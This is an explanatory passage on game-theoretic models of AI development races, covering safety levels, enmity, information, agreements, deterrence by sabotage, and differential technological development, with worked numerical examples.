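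In the two-developer game described earlier, each developer either tested its system or skipped testing, and skipping was always better for that developer. In this model, a team can choose any level of precaution, and a team that wins recklessly may be ruined by a disaster it causes. Each team therefore has a selfish reason to take some precautions, and the question is what level it will choose.

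### The rules of the race

- There are *n* teams.
- Each team has a *capability*, *c*, which is how fast it could build the AI if it took no precautions. Capabilities are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ (the Greek letter mu).
- Each team chooses a *safety level*, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins.
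- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's safety level matters.
- All teams have the same *enmity*, *e*, from 0 to 1, which measures how much worse it is for a team if a rival wins safely than if it wins safely itself.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

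Enmity can come from hatred, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that it can also be high because the technology would give the winner a great deal of power. Even bitter rivals would probably not cut many corners to build a slightly better tank. Conversely, they presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany.

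The maximum capability, μ, sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Going from no precautions to complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If μ is 10, the gaps in capability between teams are usually larger than one point, so a weak team can't gain much by being reckless. If μ is 0.1, a team's precautions affect its score far more than its skill does.

### When the teams know each other's capabilities

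Suppose that two teams know both capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by *D*. The leader chooses safety level *s*. To overtake it, the rival must make up the gap by going below *s* − *D*, so the best it can get by winning is a payoff just under *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

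The leader can keep its place only with a safety level of *D*/*e* or less. Going lower would reduce its payoff from winning, which is *s*, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. To overtake, the rival would have to cut its own safety level below 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of less than 0.2. If it loses, it has a 40 per cent chance of a payoff of 0.5, for an expected payoff of 0.2, so it stays behind.

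With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the risk is 80 per cent. The rival now gets nothing from the leader's success, so it would take any chance of winning, however small. The leader stays ahead only because the rival cannot cut its own safety below zero.

The teams could reach this point gradually. Suppose the leader's capability is 1, the rival's is 0.8, enmity is 0.5, and both start with complete safety. The leader's score is then 0 and the rival's is −0.2. If the rival cuts its safety to 0.79, its score rises to 0.01 and it overtakes the leader. The leader responds by cutting its own safety to 0.98, the rival cuts again, and so on until the leader's safety is 0.4 and the rival's is 0.2. At that point their scores are equal. Assuming the more capable team wins ties, the leader would lose if it were any more careful, and the rival would rather lose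 than cut its safety further.

The more capable team wins, as it would have if both had kept complete safety. When both teams sacrifice safety, neither gains an advantage over the other, just as hockey players lose their small edge once they all take off their helmets, but the race becomes more dangerous.

The useful result is that the outcome depends on how large the lead is compared with how much the teams mind losing. The percentages themselves are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure a real developer's lead in units of safety, or its enmity on a scale from 0 to 1.

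### When they know less

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know less. With *no information*, a team doesn't even know its own capability. In 2013 they thought this was close to the truth about AI, since researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Companies that publish test results for every new model are closer to the public case, although they can still conceal what they haven't released.

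With no information, all teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance when

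*s* = μ/(*en*),

or *s* = 1 if this is more than 1.

With *private information*, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A team with capability *c* then chooses

*s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

again capped at 1. For two teams this is *c*/(1 + *e*). More capable teams take more precautions, though not enough to lose their lead, so the most capable team still wins.

Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might turn out to have gives the overall risk of disaster. These are the results for a few races:

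| Race | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The zeros shouldn't reassure anyone very much, because the rules stipulate that a team can rule out disaster completely by choosing *s* = 1.

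Lowering enmity or making skill more important never increases the risk. When μ is close to zero, every team takes practically no precautions in the only equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about μ, which depends mostly on the technology, beyond favouring lines of research in which recklessness brings little advantage. They see more hope in reducing enmity through trust, shared discoveries and joint projects.

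Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. With public information, this happens because the top two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams on their own. But extra teams can reduce the danger when information is private and skill matters a lot. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is less likely to be weak. Splitting up a developer would be a poor way to get this benefit, because the new teams would already know about each other's capabilities.

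### Why knowing more can raise the danger

The most surprising result is that teams can be safer when they know less. The race in the table's first row, with two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, shows how this works.

If two teams know nothing and both choose complete safety, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning safely. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning to about 55 per cent, but its AI would fail a tenth of the time, so its chance of winning safely would fall to 49.4 per cent. Because the gap between the teams could be any size, a small cut in safety is unlikely to decide the race, and neither team makes one.

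If each team learns its own capability, the average risk of disaster rises from zero to 33 per cent. A team at 0.4 learns that it is weaker than four-fifths of possible rivals. It probably wasn't going to win anyway, so it has little to lose by cutting its safety to 0.2. A team at 1.6 has much more to lose, but it knows that weaker teams will take risks to catch up, so it cuts its safety to 0.8.

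Finally, the teams may learn each other's capabilities. If these are 1.9 and 1.7, both teams can see that the rival could take the lead with a modest cut in safety. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.2, for a risk of 80 per cent. If capabilities had stayed private, it would have chosen 0.95, for a risk of 5 per cent.

Openness can also help. If the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.2, a leader that doesn't know its rival's capability would choose a safety level of 0.6, with a 40 per cent risk of disaster. If it knows it is a full point ahead, it can choose complete safety without falling behind. Whether openness is dangerous on average depends on how often each kind of case occurs.

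Suppose that μ is 10 and *e* is still 1. With private information, the winner takes a risk only if its own capability is below 2, so both teams must be below 2. The chance of this is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. With public information, the winner takes a risk whenever the gap between the teams is less than 1, however capable they are. The chance of this is higher, at 19 per cent, because two teams are close in capability much more often than both are weak. The overall risk is 1.3 per cent with private information and 9.7 per cent with public information.

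The paper's abstract overstates this in saying that danger increases the more teams know about each other. Having no information is always at least as safe as the alternatives, but public information can be safer than private. In the last row of the table, μ is only 1, so even strong teams give up a lot of safety if they can't see who is ahead. Enmity is also only 0.5, so a team that can see it is well behind would rather let the leader win carefully. Public information is safer than private whenever *e* is below 1 and μ is smaller than *e*. So the model doesn't support a general policy of secrecy, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

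### What happens if the assumptions fail

The model is simple, so changing one assumption at a time usually shows which way the result moves. The examples below use a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, which give a risk of 60 per cent in the original model.

**The model assumes that one winner takes everything.** If the winner had to share its gains, losing would be less bad, so enmity would be lower. Cutting enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 would let the leader raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.8, reducing the risk to 20 per cent. The race would usually become safer if luck played a part, because cutting safety would no longer guarantee victory. But it would become more dangerous if the loser could launch its AI too. If the leader launched at a safety level of 0.4 and the rival at 0.2, and either system could independently cause the disaster, the risk would rise to 92 per cent even if neither team changed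 its choice. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that teams also choose less safety when the loser's precautions matter.

**The model assumes that safety only slows a team down.** Some precautions may also make a product better. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book on superintelligence, includes AI policy researcher Miles Brundage's suggestion that customers might reward ethical companies, and that safety and capability might reinforce each other in systems designed to work closely with people. If complete safety lowered a team's score by half a point instead of a whole one, the rival would have to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, so the leader could choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4. If precautions raised a team's score, every team would choose complete safety without any regulator.

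This objection holds for some precautions but not others. Customers want a system that follows their instructions, so work on that may pay for itself. But a developer that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious one, as Bengio and colleagues observe. The model fits best where the public needs a precaution that customers won't notice.

**The model assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, including the one that causes it.** If that team lost less, it would take more risks. Suppose the team that caused a disaster kept a payoff of 0.1 while its rival got 0. The trailing team would then find overtaking more attractive, the leader would have to cut its safety from 0.4 to 0.2, and the risk of disaster would rise to 80 per cent. The payoffs don't include people outside the race, so a developer who cares nothing about them could still behave exactly as the model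 predicts.

A disaster that was worse for all the teams would make them more careful. Enmity, *e*, is what a team loses if a rival wins safely, divided by what it loses in a disaster. If winning is worth 10 to a team, losing 5 and disaster 0, then *e* is 5/10. If disaster is worth −10 instead, *e* is 5/20 and the risk falls from 60 to 20 per cent. A team that feared extinction far more than defeat would have a very low *e*, even if it detested its rival.

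**Everyone knows the risk.** The model assumes that the teams know exactly how likely a disaster is at each safety level, which is not true of any real AI developer. If they overestimated the danger, they would be more careful, and if they underestimated it, they would be less so. Suppose the rival thinks that disaster is only half as likely as it really is. It would then try to overtake whenever it could, and the leader would have to cut its safety level to 0.2, where the rival could not overtake it even by abandoning safety altogether. The risk would again be 80 per cent. This could happen even if the leader judged the danger correctly, because one overconfident competitor close behind is enough to force it to cut its own safety. If nobody knows how to make the system completely safe, a safety level of 1 is unavailable, and even a developer with a huge lead would be taking a risk.

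**The developers cannot make an agreement.** This assumption may matter most. In the equilibrium with a 60 per cent risk, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the rival's is 0.2. If both promised complete safety and kept the promise, the leader would still win, but both would gain, with the leader's payoff rising to 1 and the rival's to 0.5.

But the rival could break its promise, cut its safety to just under 0.8, and win with a payoff of nearly 0.8, so the leader won't rely on the promise unless it can check that the rival is keeping it. An agreement is even harder to reach at an enmity of 1, because the rival gets nothing from the leader's success and has no reason to sign.

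A contract might solve part of the problem by changing what the teams are competing for. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) finds that firms in this model would often gain by agreeing that the winner will give away much of its profits, provided that every firm joins and the promise is credible.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, call the model static because the teams choose their safety levels once and can't respond to what they later see. In a race that unfolds over time, a team could stop, let its rival see that it had stopped, and wait for the rival to do the same. Observing a rival could then make both teams safer, whereas in the original model it can only help a team work out how much safety it must give up. An inspector verifying an agreement would also learn how far ahead each team was, and if the agreement then collapsed when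 the two teams were nearly level, they would be in the most dangerous race the model allows.

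## What later race models change

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the slightest advantage decides the race, that teams choose their precautions only once, and that nobody can wait for safer technology. Later models drop these assumptions one at a time, and some of the original conclusions reverse.

### Luck and information

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the original model's capabilities, safety levels and enmity, but add luck. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂ (capability minus safety), the first wins with probability

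1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where exp(*x*) means 2.718 to the power *x*. The number *m* is the race's *decisiveness*. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77 per cent when *m* is 6, and near certainty when *m* is 50. The original model is the limit as *m* becomes infinite.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes the race safer. In the main numerical example, with enmity at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public information about capabilities is safer than private information when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6, and more dangerous above it. Two states that know they are equally capable are tempted to cut safety only if a small cut is likely to win the race. When luck matters more, that temptation fades quickly, while openness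 still shows weak states that they are too far behind to gain much by cutting safety.

The Cold War offers an example of each effect. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles without proving the claim. The United States thought it was behind and rushed to build missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Proof of the true numbers might have prevented the rush. The Sputnik satellite, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and it set off the space race. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, since Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit. In the missile case, the United States also held a false belief about its rival, whereas the states in the model are uncertain but not deceived.

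Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the path to a bomb was much clearer and the research was secret. If AI follows the same course, sharing information could be helpful early on and harmful near the end. Nobody knows how to measure *m* for AI.

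### Waiting for safer technology

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) let two states wait before deploying a technology. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. A state at level 3 can deploy the technology without risk. A state at level 2 can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or hold off. A state at level 1 has only the weaker version, which it understands poorly. Winning is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1 to both states, and losing is worth −*e*, where *e* is enmity.

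One result is that making a technology safer can lead to more disasters. Suppose a government chooses a weapon with a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster over a more powerful one with a 20 per cent chance. If researchers cut the powerful weapon's risk to 15 per cent, the government may switch to it, tripling the risk it takes. Economists call this *risk compensation*.

In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version a state has carries a risk above about 20 per cent, both states wait while the gap between them lasts. Between 17 and 20 per cent, only the state that is behind waits. Below 17 per cent, both deploy their most powerful version straight away. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make this race more dangerous, though a large enough cut would make it safer. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers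 should sometimes delay sharing partial safety advances, or work on making less powerful versions safe.

The effect may cancel only part of the benefit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs that divide their computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. If a rule raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs raise their capability share from 50 to 75 per cent. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 54 per cent.

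The other main result in *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that closing the gap between competitors can make a race safer. In the original model with public information, a larger lead is always at least as safe as a smaller one. In the later model, a laggard with weak technology waits, but one with effective technology that it doesn't yet understand may gamble if enmity is also high. If it caught up, it could deploy something equally powerful with less risk. The human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also took more risks when they were behind.

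This doesn't mean that other countries should help a laggard catch up. In the same model, helping the leader pull further ahead could also reduce the risk, by making the laggard give up, and it would be hard to know which situation the rivals were in. Stafford and colleagues prefer reducing enmity, which never raises the risk in their model.

### How long the race lasts

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy more successful players instead of calculating the best move. Developers race in pairs over many rounds. A safe developer pays a cost and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one moves at a higher speed, *s*, but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains. Some developers start out safe, then copy their rival's previous move.

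In a short race, the final prize matters far more than profits along the way. The table shows approximate payoffs per round when *s* is 1.5. One unit is the prize divided by the number of rounds a safe developer needs, so finishing sooner raises the payoff per round.

| Chance of setback | Each of two safe developers | Unsafe developer against a safe one | Each of two unsafe developers | What spreads |
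|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Unsafe development |
| **60%** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Unsafe development |
| **90%** | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.075 | Safe development |

A safe developer gets almost nothing against an unsafe one. At 60 per cent, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would earn more if all were safe. When *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, developers do better if all are safe, but safe development spreads only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). Regulation is useful between these two thresholds, which are 33 and 78 per cent when *s* is 1.5. Adding more developers widens this range.

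In a long race, the profits earned each round matter more than the prize for winning, and developers can be more cautious than is profitable. Suppose the market is worth 4 per round, safety costs 1, the chance of a setback is 20 per cent, and inspectors catch unsafe work half the time. Two safe developers then earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones would average 1.2 each, but safe development still spreads. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

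That advice doesn't apply to civilization-scale technologies, because Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' own payoffs. Even when they let a setback spread, it reaches only other participants in the race. Counting harm to everyone else would make unsafe development look much worse. The more useful lesson is that developers who think the prize is close have a stronger reason to skimp on safety, whether or not they are right.

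### Firms that can slow down together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents what is probably the most informative recent model of whether AI companies could slow down without government intervention. Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which it can change at any moment. Safety advances independently at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster can strike and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β.

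In the simplest version, the disaster rate is a constant, λ, whenever capability is ahead of safety. If both firms race instead of *pacing* (advancing only as fast as safety does), their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If one firm paces while its rival races, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, these numbers are 0.5 and 1, and they divide the possibilities into three:

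- **λ below 0.5:** The firms can't sustain pacing, because the extra growth is worth the danger.
- **λ between 0.5 and 1:** Racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm will pace if it expects the other to, and race if it expects the other to race.
- **λ above 1:** Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. A firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

In the middle range, the firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either stops pacing. This requires no regulator, but each firm has to notice a breach soon enough. If firms can hide new models before release, a cheating firm can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. With a discount rate of 3 and λ at 0.8, pacing survives a detection delay of up to about 0.35, where 1 is the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. With λ at 0.6, the limit is only 0.09. Fudenberg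 and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who can inspect unreleased models.

This offers some hope that frightened competitors will restrain themselves. But the firms in the model know the disaster rate λ, whereas real companies disagree about it, and a company that underestimates λ may race when pacing would serve it better. In the model, safety also improves steadily whatever the firms do. If safety progress depended on working with the most advanced systems, or if the firms funded it themselves, slowing down might achieve less.

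### The number of competitors

In Gan's model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The risk is 53 per cent with two racing labs and 81 per cent with four. If the three labs instead followed a common rule that set the best pace for them as a group, the same progress would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 per cent.

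These are not estimates of the real risk. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the strength of competition so that three labs choose the assumed speed. The model therefore can't show that competition drives real labs, but it does show why safety audits alone might not slow them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for audits but sets no limit on speed, so each lab would still gain as much as before from going faster.

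*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that as the number of firms grows, they put more of their resources into speed and less into safety. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI and still keep building it.

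### The Manhattan Trap

A government might accept all this and still race because it fears a rival getting superintelligence first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this reasoning is self-defeating. It depends on the assumptions that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. But if both assumptions are true, a rival that saw the United States about to succeed would have a strong reason to attack first. A system able to defeat any army could also be disastrous if its developers lost control of it, and whoever did control it could threaten liberal democracy at home.

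Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a *trust dilemma* rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each would prefer to hold back if it could be sure the other would too.

Which of the two is right depends on how much a country loses by coming second. In the model behind *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, and a country that races has an 85 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. Suppose that the two countries are level, that racing alone would raise a country's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent, and that a disaster is worth 0 and depends only on the winner's precautions. Then:

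- If *W* is below about 0.10, neither country wants to race.
- If *W* is between 0.10 and 0.39, each country wants to do whatever the other does. This is the trust dilemma.
- If *W* is above 0.39, each country races whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma.

That is a problem for Katzke and Futerman's argument, because a decisive military advantage means that *W* is close to 1. At *W* = 1, a country whose rival holds back has an even chance of winning if it also holds back and an 82 per cent chance if it races, so it will race unless the combined risk of war and loss of control from racing is more than about 39 per cent. Their argument can still hold if the risk is that high, but a government that puts it at 15 per cent will still expect to gain by racing. Other developers may also be outside any agreement between the two countries.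 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns, although few of these could have rivalled a superpower.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a model in which threats, rather than trust, restrain states. They call it *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Because each state expects this response, none makes the attempt.

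Suppose a successful dash for superintelligence is worth *G*, a sabotaged one brings a loss of *C*, and the chance of sabotage is *q*. The dash isn't worth attempting if *q* is above *G*/(*G* + *C*). If *G* is 10 and *C* is 2, rivals must be able to stop the dash more than 83 per cent of the time to deter it. Sabotage has to be even more reliable if superintelligence looks more valuable.

There are several reasons to doubt that it would be reliable:

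- **Detection.** A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a dash for superintelligence may look much like ordinary commercial research. Rivals might notice too late, especially if AI is speeding up the work, or they might attack a harmless project by mistake.
- **Escalation.** Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country is an act of war. A government might not believe that its rival would do it, and if the rival did, the result could be the very conflict that Katzke and Futerman fear.
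- **Accidents.** MAIM is meant to stop one state from pulling far ahead. Two states could advance side by side, each too slowly to provoke an attack, and still lose control of their systems.

A defender can reply that covert sabotage is less provocative than bombing, and that even an unreliable threat may buy time for negotiation. That is plausible, but both sides would need to know what counts as a dash and be able to detect one under way, which is much of what they would need for a treaty.

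A treaty could also rely on rewards. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Neither side then has a reason to break the deal. If the prize for winning is large, the deal prevents a race only when the gap between the two sides is neither too wide nor too narrow.

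### Where the models disagree

| Change | Where it lowers risk | Where it fails or backfires |
|---|---|---|
| **Fewer competitors** | Gan; Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Armstrong and colleagues, if capabilities are private and skill matters a lot |
| **A larger lead** | Armstrong and colleagues, if capabilities are public | Stafford and colleagues, if enmity is high and the laggard is capable |
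| **More information** | Emery-Xu and colleagues, if luck matters; Fudenberg and Koh, if it exposes cheating quickly | Emery-Xu and colleagues, if small leads are decisive and enmity is high |
| **Penalties for unsafe work** | Han and colleagues, in short races with intermediate risk | Han and colleagues, who find that penalties can reduce developers' payoffs when risk is low |
| **Verified agreements** | Gan, if a rule on speed binds every lab; Stafford and Trager, if the leader shares technology | Stafford and Trager, if the prize is large and the gap is too wide or too narrow |

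The models also differ on whether one competitor should slow down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can credibly commit to more safety, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends partly on the number of labs, *N*. Rivals also slow down only if the prize for winning is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each surviving lab keeps whether it wins or loses. With four labs, the prize must be more than eight times as large, and if it is smaller, rivals speed up. With two labs, the condition always holds, so restraint by one side is more promising between two superpowers than in a crowded industry.

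## Whether protection can be developed first

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, so firms that fear a disaster can only slow down and wait. In practice, governments and research funders can change that speed. The principle of *differential technological development*, which comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, is to speed up protection while slowing dangerous technologies. That paper was about threats to humanity's whole future, but by 2019 Bostrom was also applying the principle to technologies that could devastate civilization without ending it.

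The principle doesn't require anyone to stop a technology for good. Bostrom argues that the order of inventions matters even if people will eventually invent everything they can. If protection can't come first, a shorter wait for it gives temporary measures, or luck, a better chance of lasting until it arrives. He suggests speeding up outbreak monitoring and ways to detect secret weapons programmes, and avoiding any form of geoengineering that would let one person drastically alter the climate.

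In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish *risk-increasing* technologies from several kinds that reduce risk. A *safety* technology makes the risky technology itself less dangerous, like a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. A *defensive* technology protects people without changing the risky technology, like a vaccine. A *substitute* offers similar benefits with less risk, like solar power in place of coal.

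Safety technologies and defensive technologies depend on different people's cooperation. A safety technology helps only if the builders of the dangerous system use it, and a developer in a hurry may not. A defensive technology such as a vaccine doesn't need the attacker's cooperation, but potential victims have to take it. Safety technologies also encourage risk compensation, in which a developer responds to a safer system by deploying a more powerful one. There may be no outside defence against a misaligned superintelligence, in which case humanity would depend on safety technology that a racing developer is tempted to skip.

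### What a shorter gap is worth

If a new technology carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster each month until protection arrives, and protection takes 24 months, the chance of avoiding disaster until then is 0.98²⁴, or about 62 per cent. The chance of disaster is therefore about 38 per cent. The table shows how this changes with the monthly risk and the time protection takes to arrive.

| Period of vulnerability | Monthly risk | Chance of disaster |
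|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2% | 38% |
| 12 months | 2% | 22% |
| 24 months | 1% | 21% |
| 12 months | 1% | 11% |
| 10 years | 2% | 91% |

If a technology would arrive in month 36 and the defence against it in month 60, developers could shorten the gap to 12 months by delaying the technology to month 48, or researchers could do so by finishing the defence by month 48. These two approaches pose very different practical problems.

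A delay works only if everyone who could build the technology waits. Suppose that one company would succeed in month 36 and a rival in month 39. If only the leader waits a year, the rival still succeeds in month 39, so the gap between the technology and the defence against it shrinks by only three months, and the chance of disaster falls from 38 to 35 per cent. Developing the defence faster helps no matter who builds the technology first, needs no treaty, and doesn't postpone the technology's benefits.

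But researchers may need the dangerous technology before they can work on the defence, as vaccine developers need to know what a virus looks like. If all the defensive work has to wait for the technology, delaying the technology by a year also delays the defence by a year, and the gap stays at 24 months. Delay is most useful when the defence advances steadily on its own and extra money would hardly speed it up. AI safety is probably a mixture, since researchers can do some of the work with theory or small models but need the most advanced systems for the rest.

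### Decentralized defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for a political version of the principle, which he calls *d/acc*, in his essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that let people protect themselves without a central authority deciding who is dangerous. Cleaner indoor air, for example, would slow a pandemic whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. He also argues that places that are easy to defend tend to be freer, citing mountainous Switzerland.

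For the dangers it covers, this form of protection is much more attractive than universal surveillance. It does little about a race between states, though, because air filters won't stop a government from deploying superintelligence too early. Decentralization can also spread the danger along with the defence. If a company openly releases a biological AI model, vaccine designers can use it, but so can someone trying to make a pathogen.

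Buterin partly accepts that defence may not be enough. In a 2025 follow-up essay, he suggested that if milder measures looked too weak, the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. This could give the world more time to develop defences, but it would require centralized control by a few international bodies.

### Why the order is hard to control

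People have to recognize that a technology is dangerous before they can slow it down. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge describes the problem now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. Controlling a technology is easy when it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the economy depends on the technology, and control is slow and expensive. Collingridge gives the example of a British royal commission in the early twentieth century that thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

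His advice was to keep technologies easy to change, so that people can correct mistakes when they find them. That is sensible for cars but doesn't work if the first mistake is catastrophic. The dilemma is less severe when people can foresee the harm, as they can with an engineered pandemic. Sandbrink and colleagues add that changing the relative timing of technologies can still help after a harmful one has spread, as clean energy does now.

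Many technologies are *dual-use*, meaning that the same knowledge serves protection and harm. Suppose that a research programme brings the defence forward by 12 months but also the danger by six. The gap then shrinks from 24 months to 18 instead of 12, and the chance of disaster falls to 30 per cent instead of 22. If the programme sped up the danger more than the defence, it would widen the gap and raise the chance of disaster.

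A defence that people have to install everywhere also gives full protection only once it has spread. Suppose the monthly risk of disaster is 2 per cent until the defence arrives after 12 months, then falls steadily to zero over the 24 months it takes to spread. The total chance of disaster is then about 38 per cent, the same as if the defence had arrived a year later and everyone had installed it at once. The chance would be higher if attackers could always find the places that were still unprotected.

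Some harms may have no defence. Bostrom thinks this may be true of nuclear explosions. He says that differential development can't by itself solve a vulnerability in which destruction keeps its advantage even when technology is fully mature. Delay still gives people more years before the danger begins, which many would value, but it doesn't reduce the danger once it arrives.

### Whether faster growth could be safer

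The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that slowing technology in general could increase the total risk. Thorstad had objected that Aschenbrenner's earlier model treated consumption as the source of danger. The joint model makes the danger depend on technology, which answers part of that objection.

Their argument starts from the fact that stopping growth isn't safe if dangerous technology already exists. Suppose humanity is in a stage of development with a 0.5 per cent risk of catastrophe each year. If this stage lasts 100 years, the total risk is 39 per cent. If growth is twice as fast and the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is 22 per cent. If growth stops and humanity stays in this stage for 1,000 years, the total risk is over 99 per cent.

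The dangerous stage ends because richer societies spend more on safety. Suppose a person's wellbeing in a year is 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of the level at which life is barely worth living. At *c* = 10, the person would give up about 8 per cent of their consumption to remove a 1 per cent chance of losing that year of life. At *c* = 20, they would give up about 16 per cent, so someone twice as rich would spend about four times as much on the same protection.

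This can fail in several ways:

- **Extra consumption stays too valuable.** If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of *c* instead, the share that the person would give up goes only from 2.3 to 3.0 per cent. Spending on safety may then grow too slowly to keep up with new dangers.
- **Safety spending doesn't work well enough.** If each advance adds more danger than people can afford to remove, the dangerous stage never ends.
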